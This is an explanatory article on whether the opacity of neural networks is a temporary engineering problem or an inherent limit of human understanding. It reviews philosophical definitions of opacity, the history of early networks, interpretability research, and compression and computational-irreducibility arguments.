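# Whether AI opacity is a temporary engineering problem or an inherent limit of understanding

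## What it means to say an AI system cannot be understood

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know the workings that matter for what the system does. People use the term mostly for neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing systems. Engineers can read every number inside a network they have built, yet nobody can fully explain why a large one produces a particular output. On the temporary view, more research can remove this opacity, while on the limit view, some of it will remain because human understanding is finite.

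Philosophers have not settled whether AI opacity is temporary or inherent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) writes that AI's successes in gaining knowledge are "not (yet) fully understood", and the brackets around "yet" leave open whether they ever will be. Beisbart adds that even computer scientists struggle to say why a system gives a certain output for a given input, or why some models do so well on new data. Whether people may rely on the output is a separate question. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, a high fraction of them very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record gives people good grounds to believe its next prediction, and a biologist can have those grounds without knowing how the network reached it.

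### How a short program produces an unreadable network

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A typical neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a system that assesses loan applications. The system's first layer receives an applicant's income, age and home address as numbers. Its last layer outputs one number, the estimated risk that the applicant will not repay.

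A training program, not a person, sets the network's weights, which start out random. The program feeds in the record of a past borrower, compares the network's estimate with what the borrower did, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would shrink or enlarge the error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error and moves on to more records. After many rounds the estimates are good, and the weights encode whatever regularities in the data the estimates rely on. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes the opacity of such systems to their complexity and to their being "trained rather than programmed".

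Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording can inspect all of them, yet they report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

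Lillicrap and Kording base their diagnosis on compressibility, the degree to which a short description can replace a long one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly compact way to judge a Go position, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the everyday world to resemble Go, because so much of what they must store doesn't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. A system has to learn such facts one by one, for balloons and for thousands of other things.

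Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained network. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "car" or "French text". Features do not always correspond to single neurons, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's internal activity into features. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out one step or task. In the loan network, "unstable income" might be a feature, and the parts that derive it from an applicant's record and pass it on to the risk estimate would form a circuit. This vocabulary is a candidate for the intermediate language between the raw weights and the training code that Lillicrap and Kording said was missing in 2019. They proposed a demanding test, that people with a useful language of this kind could write a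 powerful network directly, without training it.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Most philosophers start from a definition of opacity that predates the current AI boom and concerns computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

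Whether a system is opaque depends heavily on what counts as a relevant element. For Humphreys, this varies with the process and the person. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik gives a more precise definition for AI, in which a relevant element is one that a person can cite to explain some other element or the final output. The relevant elements may therefore be different for an engineer than for a bank teller, who needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on. Even an engineer who knows every weight could lack the elements needed for an explanation, since many networks develop high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights.

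Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Speed is a weak reason because, as Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and an engineer can read the log afterwards. The obstacle is size, since checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not see how the steps together produce the result. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys's idea to large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, and observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. Creel's reply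 answers that point, but not the post's further remark that surveying the steps afterwards may also be impossible in some cases.

Zednik reads the "impossible" in essential opacity as a practical limit that depends on a person's time, money and computing power. Better analytic tools can therefore "reduce the scope of the impossible", even if some systems stay opaque with the best tools. One passage in Humphreys supports this reading. Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity of the link between model and application would disappear. A better description would then have removed the opacity without any change in the people using it.

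People who hold the temporary view and people who hold the limit view agree that large networks are now opaque to everyone. Those who hold the limit view say that some of this opacity is essential for human beings, and that no new description will bring all the relevant elements within reach. Those who hold the temporary view answer that the elements only look unreachable because nobody has found the right description yet.

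### The opacity that research could remove

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of training, and the scale and complexity of the systems themselves. A bank may refuse to show anyone its loan network. If it does publish the network, most applicants cannot read it, and an expert with full access may still fail to see why a certain applicant scored badly. A court order or a change of company policy can end the secrecy, and teaching can make up for the lack of training, without any scientific discovery. Burrell attributed the remaining difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel). Only this third source is fully a research problem, and it is the only one the two views disagree about.

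Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with its specific hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. An example at the level of code comes from the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, whose scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages and found programming errors that their field had not noticed.

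Careful engineering can greatly reduce the opacity of code and of particular runs. Engineers can already see a trained network fairly well at both levels, because they have its code and weights and can, at least in smaller networks, trace one image through every neuron. They lack functional transparency, because they know the algorithm that trained the network but not the algorithm it learned.

Work on the other levels can still be useful. Creel describes how Google researchers started from random noise and gradually adjusted it towards whatever an image network classed as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, probably because the training photographs had so often included someone lifting the weight. The researchers could correct this quirk in the data with different photographs, but the learned algorithm remained about as mysterious as before. Creel believes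 that complex computation will always keep some "ineliminable" opacity, but that philosophers were wrong to give up on transparency because of it, since knowledge at one level is often enough for the purpose. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, also divides the problem, and argues that each of two kinds of network opacity stems from a single property of the network. If that is right, a method that reduces one kind may not reduce the other.

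### Three grades of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system can want very different things. Suppose the loan network has 50,000 weights and has just turned down an applicant.

A complete explanation of an AI system is an account that a person can grasp and that is exactly right for every output. A loan officer who had one for a loan-scoring network could work out any possible applicant's score, and say why the applicant got it, without running the network. A list of the network's 50,000 weights is not a complete explanation, because nobody can take it in. A summary such as "low income and missed payments raise the risk" also falls short, because it is wrong about some applicants.

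A working explanation is a simplified account of a mechanism that is good enough to predict or change behaviour within stated bounds. Suppose the bank's engineers find a circuit that raises the risk estimate when an applicant has both short spells in jobs and frequent changes of address. They predict that switching it off will lower the estimates for people who move often. The prediction holds for salaried applicants but fails for the self-employed. The engineers now have a working explanation for salaried applicants, and they know it does not cover the self-employed.

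An explanation of a decision gives the affected person the reasons for one output. For a refused loan, these might be two missed payments last year and a requested amount nearly as large as the applicant's annual income. The explanation need not mention neurons. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, argue that a legal right to an explanation is aimed at this kind of justification and does not require a full account of how the system works. It still requires some account, because reasons that sound sensible but had no influence on the score would not explain the refusal.

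Beisbart and Räz also describe a dilemma that explains why the grades have to be kept separate. Accounts of deep networks seem to be either too complicated to use or, once simplified, false. They suggest requiring an explanation to be true while allowing understanding to rest on a simplified model, provided that its users know where it goes wrong. They admit that this is controversial, since some philosophers hold that understanding a thing is the same as knowing an explanation of it. Working explanations depend on the suggestion being at least roughly right. Engineering practice gives some reason to think it is, because the bank's engineers can use their circuit to alter scores on purpose, which they could not do if their understanding were an illusion.

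### The case for each view

The best argument for the temporary view is that researchers have full access to an artificial network, while neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain. As Lillicrap and Kording stress, researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment they like, so the task must be far easier than understanding a brain, and science has done seemingly impossible things before. The high-level representations that Zednik mentions suggest that there is structure to find above the level of the weights. Humphreys's remark about exact solutions shows how a new description can make an unmanageable process manageable. In physics, for example, nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict and control much of what the gas does.

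Those who hold the limit view can grant all of this access and still argue that a network contains too much information for a person to understand. If a network works well because it has absorbed a vast number of separate facts about a complicated world, any exactly correct account of it must include those facts in some form, and no notation will make them compact enough for a person to hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison with gases for this reason. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Trained weights seem more like brain cells in this respect. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people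 could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it concerns attempts to build smaller networks and has little bearing on other kinds of description. A mechanism can also store many facts without being obscure. Anyone can understand how a dictionary works without knowing most of the words in it. A defender of the limit view will reply that a dictionary keeps its entries separate from its look-up method, whereas the same weights in a network may both store facts and retrieve them. Much of the dispute depends on whether the two can be separated in trained networks, which is an empirical question.

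Some versions of the limit view rely on a comparison with the brain instead. Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, proposes that opacity may be a natural feature of complex systems, and that people struggle to understand networks for much the same reason that they struggle to understand brains. The similarity is real, but it doesn't show that the opacity of networks is permanent, since two things can be equally baffling today and one can still be understood long before the other. Lillicrap and Kording take neither side. They allow that people may one day understand such networks, and they recommend that researchers also look for a proof that this is impossible.

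### Whose understanding counts

A thousand people who divide the work may understand a system that no single person could. Large scientific projects, for example, are routinely opaque to each of their members, who rely on colleagues for the parts they do not know. Boge and Paul Grünke therefore add a level to Humphreys's scheme. They call a process essentially opaque if an individual cannot know all its relevant elements, and fundamentally opaque if *no one* can.

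AI fits awkwardly into that arrangement. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists can depend on each other in this way only because each can be held to account, that an AI application cannot be, and that many of the applications now in use are essentially opaque. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, answers that many of the machine-learning models in scientific use are transparent. This is a fair correction about science as a whole, but it gives little reassurance about the largest networks. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, disputes Humphreys's pessimism on other grounds, arguing that scientists keep meaningful control over important parts of a machine-learning system even when they do not understand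 its internal representations. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), philosophers' pessimism about opaque models is hard to reconcile with the discoveries that scientists have made with them. The last two replies show that a community can do good science with a network it does not understand, but they leave open whether the community could come to understand it.

People might also use AI to help them understand a network. Lillicrap and Kording raised the possibility that humans will never understand a trained network but that some future superhuman AI will. That was speculation in 2019. By 2026, Beisbart had listed among AI's achievements the work of 10,000 OpenAI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, so it is no longer far-fetched that AI systems might find structure in networks that people have missed.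 They would have to investigate, as people do, because a language model has no special access to its own workings, as Crooked Timber notes of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Using one AI system to explain another would count against the view that opacity is an inherent limit only if people could understand the explanation. Suppose an AI system reports that a bank's loan network is sound, but its reasons are too long for anyone to follow. The bank has gained a reliable adviser, but the report is no evidence against an inherent limit. If the system instead finds a description of the network that is exact and short enough for a loan officer to learn, an officer who learns it understands the network, even though an AI system found the description.

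## The claim that humans will never understand AI, and its history since 1956

In 2023 the sociologist David Beer put a version of the limit view to general readers, in an essay about the history of neural networks. The Conversation published it first, under a headline about how AI "will soon become impossible" for humans to understand. BBC Future then ran it on 7 April as "Why humans will never understand AI". Beer's argument has five steps:

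1. The people who built early neural networks did not understand how those networks worked.
2. They took the brain as their template, and they did not understand the brain either.
3. The field came to prize opacity, so that a system nobody could explain seemed more advanced.
4. Networks have gained many more layers since then, and the added layers make an output harder to trace back to its input.
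5. People are therefore likely to understand AI less as it affects their lives more.

Beer makes two historical claims, one about what the builders knew and one about what they valued, and a forecast. The forecast could be false even if both historical claims are true.

### Taylor's learning machine

Beer's account begins in 1956 with Jack Cowan, later a mathematician and theoretical biologist, who was then in his early twenties and spending a year in London. Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor of University College London, who had spent several years building by hand a machine that Cowan described to Husbands in *An Interview with Jack Cowan* as "one of the very first learning machines". It could learn to connect one pattern with another, but Cowan could not get Taylor to explain how. Cowan believed that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on", and complained in the mid-1990s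 that the published papers still did not make it clear. Beer takes this as a sign that "the unknown is deeply embedded in neural networks".

Yet Cowan and Sharp's *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence* (1988) had explained the principle some years before Cowan made that complaint. Taylor's first network had a layer of units between its sensors and its outputs, and the strength of every connection could change. A connection grew stronger whenever a signal passing along it helped to activate the unit at the far end. If a circle already triggered a response and a square did not, an operator could show the two together repeatedly. This strengthened the connections from the square to the responding units until the square alone triggered the response, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell.

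Taylor could also state the principle behind his work. According to Panorama's *Machine to copy brain's methods* (1960), he held that nerve impulses change how well the junctions between nerve cells pass on later signals. He was building a larger machine based on that theory, with about 4,000 electronic tubes. The magazine's reporter expected it to recognise the letter O almost at once but to need practice before it could tell an O from a Q.

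None of this proves that Taylor understood the machine Cowan saw. A person can know a learning rule without knowing which connections it has strengthened in a room full of hand-built circuits, or why the machine fails on a certain pattern. But Cowan was recalling a single visit almost forty years later, and a fuller write-up could have answered the complaint about the papers. Cowan and Sharp add that Karl Steinbuch introduced a very similar network soon afterwards, and that people can readily analyse its performance because its mathematics is so simple. Taylor's machine probably remained opaque because it was not analysed and documented enough, rather than because it was inherently impossible to understand.

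### Small networks that researchers learned to read

Beer's other main source is the psychologist David Rumelhart, who began building neural network models with Jay McClelland in the late 1970s. Rumelhart remembered "hours and hours and hours of tinkering" and said of the results, "We didn't understand why they worked or why they didn't work". He was describing the start of a long collaboration, and the remark probably comes from Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (1993), an oral-history recording. In the Golden Goose Award's *AWARDEES*, McClelland instead stressed Rumelhart's ability to turn vague ideas into explicit models "so that their implications could be fully explored".

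By the mid-1980s Rumelhart and others were training networks by back-propagation, which calculates the weight changes that reduce errors. People could explain some of these networks completely. Cowan and Sharp describe one that learned "exclusive or", a rule whose answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training took 558 passes through the four possible pairs of inputs. The trained network has one hidden unit, meaning a unit that is neither an input nor the final output. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are off, and it then turns the output off. When both inputs are on, they turn the output off themselves. When only one input is on, it doesn't suppress the output enough to turn it off, so the output stays on. This explanation takes only a few minutes to learn.

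Another network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and could answer questions such as who Colin's aunts were. After about 1,500 training examples, one of its 30 hidden units separated English people from Italian people, and another tracked which branch of the family a person came from. Those two distinctions don't account for every answer, but they help explain how the network could correctly answer questions about relationships it had not seen in training.

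NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud, was harder to interpret. It had 80 hidden units. It pronounced its training text, taken from a child's speech, with about 95 percent accuracy, and new text from the same child with 78 percent. Cowan and Sharp describe one hidden unit as responding to many attributes of a string of letters at once, without giving it a simple label.

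Researchers did come to understand some small networks of that era, which Beer omits from his history. This is only modestly reassuring about today's systems. McClelland points out in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* that Rumelhart's networks had very few input units, whereas current models may have thousands of intermediate layers. If a unit in a network the size of NETtalk was already hard to label simply, success with the exclusive-or network gives little reason to expect the same with a chatbot.

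### The brain as a template

Early researchers had the brain in mind, and they knew how little they understood it. Beer quotes James Anderson, who worked on neural networks for decades, as saying in 1998 that the major discovery of brain research seemed to be "an awareness that we really don't know what is going on". But this ignorance about the brain would extend to artificial neural networks only if they copied the parts of the brain that nobody understands. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who designed the first artificial neurons in 1943, left out nearly all of those parts. Cowan and Sharp describe McCulloch and Pitts's units as "simple logical switches, quite unlike real neurons".

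Researchers have used artificial networks to learn about brains. Richard Andersen and David Zipser trained one to locate an object from the position of the eyes and of the object's image on the retina. Its hidden units came to respond much like neurons in a part of the monkey's brain that does the same job.

### Whether the field valued mystery

Beer writes of "a long-held pursuit of the unexplainable" and finds it even in the field's terms "deep" learning and "hidden" layers. These terms are poor evidence, because "hidden" only means that a layer lies between the input and the output. Several of the people Beer cites also provide evidence against such a pursuit. The physicist Leon Cooper recalled that people in the 1960s placed work on the brain model "among the deep mysteries", and by Beer's account this made them sceptical of neural networks. Cowan wondered whether there was "something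 fishy" about Taylor's machine. Teuvo Kohonen did dream of a self-organising system, but his example was a monitoring panel for aircraft and power stations, on which people "could see immediately what condition the system is in".

The founders had hoped to remove the mystery of the mind. In *Neural networks*, Cowan quotes McCulloch and Pitts's boast that, thanks to their theory, mind no longer "goes more ghostly than a ghost".

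The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that many researchers tolerate opacity in return for results. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, links the machine learning of the early 1950s to problems whose causal mechanisms were "ill-defined or simply unknown". Half a century later, the statistician Leo Breiman defended algorithmic models on the grounds that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", a line Fazi (2020) quotes in *Beyond Human*. People with that priority will build opaque systems without valuing opacity itself, and they will have a reason to study those systems once explanations become useful to them. The weaker claim therefore gives less support to Beer's forecast.

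### The forecast and the two headlines

Beer bases the forecast that understanding will recede mainly on the growth of networks. They had one layer in the 1960s and two or three in the 1980s, and some later had as many as 50. Explaining a network has therefore become a bigger task, but whether understanding will recede also depends on how fast people's methods improve, and Beer says very little about that. The essay covers the demand for explainable AI from the European Union and the Royal Society, but not what researchers have found by looking inside networks.

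Beer also moves between two things people might fail to understand. One is how a network produces its outputs. The other is "the influence of AI" on society, which Beer thinks people may become ever less able to explain in full. That could happen even if engineers understood every network perfectly, because a technology's influence depends on how millions of people use it.

Beer hedges his conclusion. He writes that people are "likely" to get further from explainable AI, that there is "a good chance" they will understand less, and that early researchers pursued the unknown and "maybe even the unknowable". Both headlines omit these hedges, and they disagree with each other. If AI will *soon* become impossible to understand, people may still be able to understand it now, whereas the *never* in the BBC headline rules out understanding it now or later. Only the BBC headline expresses the full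 limit view. Beer himself predicts a widening gap, which a later generation could still close.

aivancity's *Why Humans Will Never Understand AI* reproduces the BBC version's subheading, which says "we're no more certain today" than the pioneers were about how neural networks work. That is wrong for the small networks of the 1980s. Stephen Cave, who directs a research centre on AI at Cambridge, made a more careful statement when he told Radiolab (2025) that "we don't really know what they are", and also that about 50 people there were trying to find out.

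### Hill's reply: the wrong concepts

In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, Hill rejects the premise that AI is mysterious at all. Hill, a computer science lecturer who also works in philosophy, is mainly answering Matt Welsh, who had written that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Hill also cites Beer's essay as another example of this idea.

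Hill imagines a network that recognises dogs. People look inside it for units that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, and are puzzled when they find none. Hill asks why a non-human system would pick out the same features as people, who may not even know which features they use themselves. They could be going by the gait or the tilt of the head. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and Hill remarks that anyone would be surprised to find those four inside a network. Hill concludes that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that we "just can't force the results into our familiar concepts".

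Hill has a good case about single units. Freiesleben (2023) reviews the research and concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts but do not represent them in individual units. The unit that separated English from Italian relatives seems to be a counterexample, but Hill could explain it by the network's training data, which consisted of human categories. Hill makes a similar point about word data, saying it is no surprise when the structures people put in come back out.

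The claim to know *exactly* how deep learning works is true of the training method and the arithmetic, but Welsh and Beer worry about what a particular network has learned. On this question Hill comes close to restating the limit view. If people can understand a network only through familiar concepts, and its workings do not fit those concepts, they will not understand it.

Hill avoids that conclusion only if people can learn unfamiliar concepts, and one of Hill's own examples suggests that they can. Hill notes that a different kind of system might recognise dogs by their DNA, which human senses cannot detect. But people discovered DNA, learned to think in terms of it, and now use it to tell one breed from another. So although Hill gives a good reason to stop looking for a wet-nose unit, the argument does not give us reason to think that people could never learn the concepts a network does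 use.

### Fazi's argument that there may be nothing to translate

Fazi, who studies the philosophy of computation, goes further than Hill. A person might describe a handwritten zero as a vertical oval. A deep network trained on thousands of scanned zeros receives them as grids of numbers, detects patterns of lighter and darker pixels, and builds representations from those patterns that Fazi thinks no human could have formed. Fazi calls the human and machine ways of abstracting *incommensurable*, a word the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used for scientific theories that have no common measure. Fazi argues that two parties need some common experience to pass on an abstraction, and that people have none in common with a computer. Researchers who open the black box may therefore find "nothing to translate".

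The roboticist Hod Lipson similarly compared deep learning, in Scientific American in 2016, to an intelligent alien whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour, and said it would be hard for people to understand how the alien sees the world. It would be hard, but shared experience is not essential. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, and biologists can explain how it works without knowing what it is like to see with one. People can also state precisely what the hidden unit of the exclusive-or network detects, although the network had no experience in common with anybody. Fazi infers the strangeness of deep networks from general differences between people and machines, without examining the units of a trained one, so the argument cannot establish how strange a given network is.

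Fazi also reports Kuhn's point that people may be able to understand a term from another theory even if they cannot translate it into their own. Similarly, engineers might come to understand an odd feature in a network by learning when it becomes active and what changes if they remove it, without ever finding an everyday word for it. Fazi leaves room for this possibility by writing that adequate human representations of these procedures do not exist "at present" and by leaving the closing question about explanation to future research. To support the limit view, Fazi would also have to show that people cannot learn such representations, for example because any accurate description of the procedures is too long for a person to grasp.

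## The argument that exact explanations must exceed human minds

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no human will be able to understand exact explanations of some AI decisions. Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. These definitions are nearly equivalent, since an accurate explanation that nobody can understand is not comprehensible. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people, acting in new and unrestricted situations, while a tic-tac-toe program counts as fully explainable.

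### From a mortgage to a claim of impossibility

Yampolskiy begins with a mortgage lender whose network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant and then approves or refuses the loan. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and every weight. It would be accurate, but it would just be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. A shorter explanation could include only the one or two facts that counted most. The applicant would understand it, but the other facts also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

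Yampolskiy then generalises by treating explanation as compression. To be useful, an explanation has to be shorter than the full model, and to be accurate, it has to keep everything relevant to the decision. So it must work like a zip file, from which a computer can restore the original exactly. But no method can shorten every possible string of digits, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Some decisions will therefore have no explanation of this kind. An AI system could avoid them by making only decisions that it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then sometimes miss the best decision.

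Yampolskiy takes the ideal explanation of a decision to be a proof that it was right. For example, a chess program could justify giving up its queen with a proof that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be arbitrarily long, and people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Engineers could in principle rewrite any neural network as a huge tree of "if" statements, but Yampolskiy points out that people could read the tree and still not understand it. He concludes that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable".

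This conclusion is much stronger than the argument supports. The compression step shows at most that *some* decisions have no short exact explanation. The chess proof is a non-trivial explanation, and a strong player could check it. The mortgage example also fails to distinguish the lender's whole rule from a single decision. Suppose the network refuses everyone who went bankrupt in the past year, whatever the other 99 facts are. Then "you went bankrupt in March" is an exact explanation of one refusal, although it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

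Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. Yampolskiy admits that this correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about, which is a serious concession. A complete record of a network's arithmetic for one applicant is a finite proof that the network gives the answer it does. That proof is too long for a person to follow, but the incompleteness theorem doesn't concern the length of proofs.

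### Counting functions and explanations

A small calculation makes the compression step precise. Suppose a network takes 20 yes/no facts about an applicant, such as whether the applicant owns a home, and outputs yes or no. Each fact doubles the number of possible applicants, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576. A table of the network's outputs needs one bit (a 0 or 1) for each possible applicant. Each way of filling in the table is a different function, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions.

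Now allow explanations of up to 10,000 bits, which is roughly 200 words of ordinary text. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^10,000 = 2^10,001 − 1

An exact explanation gives the answer for every applicant, so it can match only one function. Fewer than one function in 2^1,038,575 therefore has an exact explanation this short. Raising the limit to a million bits, about the length of a 20,000-word booklet, still leaves the share below one in 2^48,000.

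*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the same counting method and adds a theorem about individual systems. It measures a function's complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. An explanation significantly simpler than the system by this measure must give a different answer for at least one input. If it matched the system on every input, it would compute the same function with a program shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

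Rao's theorem does not specify how often the simpler explanation errs, and it would hold even if only one answer in 1,048,576 were wrong. The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular network because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

The number of bits in a description is only a rough guide to whether a person can understand it, because a short description can still be obscure. Suppose a network learns a board game only by playing against itself. The training code and the recipe for the random starting weights might fit on a few pages. Those pages describe the trained network exactly, because anyone who runs the code under the same conditions will get the same weights. But a reader would learn almost nothing from them about why the network plays one move rather than another.

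### Trained networks are not random functions

Nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 functions are tables of answers with no pattern, and no network could learn such a function from examples. If the answers for half of the applicants reveal nothing about the other half, a network that has learned half the table can only guess at the rest. So a network that does well on new applicants must have found a pattern.

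Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured how strongly networks are biased towards simple functions. They studied functions of seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions, meaning those whose lists of answers compress well, came up far more often than others. They estimate that even with settings that weakened this bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one.

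They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining 64. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity did much better than chance when the function they had to learn was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

Trained networks are not typical functions, so the count does not show that they are beyond explanation. But "simple" here only means simple compared with a vast number of alternatives. The LLM behind a chatbot could be far simpler than a random function of the same size and still need a description longer than anyone could read in a lifetime, and experiments with seven inputs can't rule that out.

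Short approximate explanations also depend on patterns in the function. Any given explanation of a random function of 20 inputs will be right about half the time by luck, but fewer than one function in 2^179,000 has an explanation of up to 10,000 bits that is right for at least three quarters of possible applicants. Suppose instead that the loan network refuses everyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else, except for 300 combinations of facts. The rule about missed payments is then wrong for only 0.03 percent of possible applicants. Rao similarly finds that an explanation limited to one region of the inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole system.

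Whether such an approximation is good enough depends on the exceptions. If the 300 combinations include a profile that fraudsters can easily copy, the simple rule leaves out what the bank most needs to know.

### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of readable rules can cover an LLM's full abilities. If people could fully explain an LLM, Cheng reasons, they would have a set of readable rules for everything it does. Cheng equates such a set with an expert system, a kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. Because expert systems have turned out much weaker than LLMs, Cheng concludes that the advantage of LLMs lies in what the rules cannot capture.

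The comparison with the 1980s is the weak point, because it shows only that the rules people managed to write by hand were weak. Other sets of rules might not be. Yampolskiy's giant tree of "if" statements, for instance, would match its network exactly. Cheng could answer that nobody would understand the tree, but then the obstacle would again be length, which Cheng denies is the fundamental problem.

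Cheng attributes the limit to continuous coupling instead, using an ancient Chinese parable about a cook who carves an ox. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the earlier angle. Cheng holds that discrete rules cannot capture such mutual dependence even in principle. Yet physicists use one short law of gravity to describe planets that all pull on each other continuously. Despite the paper's bleak title, Cheng still thinks partial explanations are worth having because they can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

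### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

A person can know a short law and still need a great deal of calculation to find out what follows from it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its result faster than running it. The standard example is a cellular automaton, which Wolfram describes in *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics* as a line of black and white cells that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets the colour of each cell in the next line based on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours.

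Under Rule 150, a cell turns black if an odd number of those three cells are black. Under Rule 30, a cell turns black if only the left one is black, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 turns a single black cell into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001, and the pattern soon looks random.

The cellular automaton Rule 150 has a shortcut for finding the colour of a cell after 1,024 steps. It requires checking only three cells in the starting line: the one directly above and the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. The cell is black if an odd number of those three are black. No such shortcut is known for Rule 30, so *A Dissection of NKS* (2013) calls it irreducible only "as far as anyone knows". In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram goes further and holds that almost everything that looks complex to people has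 "no easy theory". He generalises from many examples, and allows that even irreducible systems may have a small amount of reducibility.

The policy writer Dean Ball applied the idea to neural networks in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Ball sees networks as emergent orders, which arise from human action without anyone designing them, as the economist Friedrich Hayek said of markets. Training searches for whatever works, whether or not it makes sense to a person. Ball thinks emergent orders are almost always inscrutable because of irreducibility. He quotes Wolfram's argument, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes. Ball expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable" but perhaps never "perfectly predictable", and warns regulators not to count on perfect explanations.

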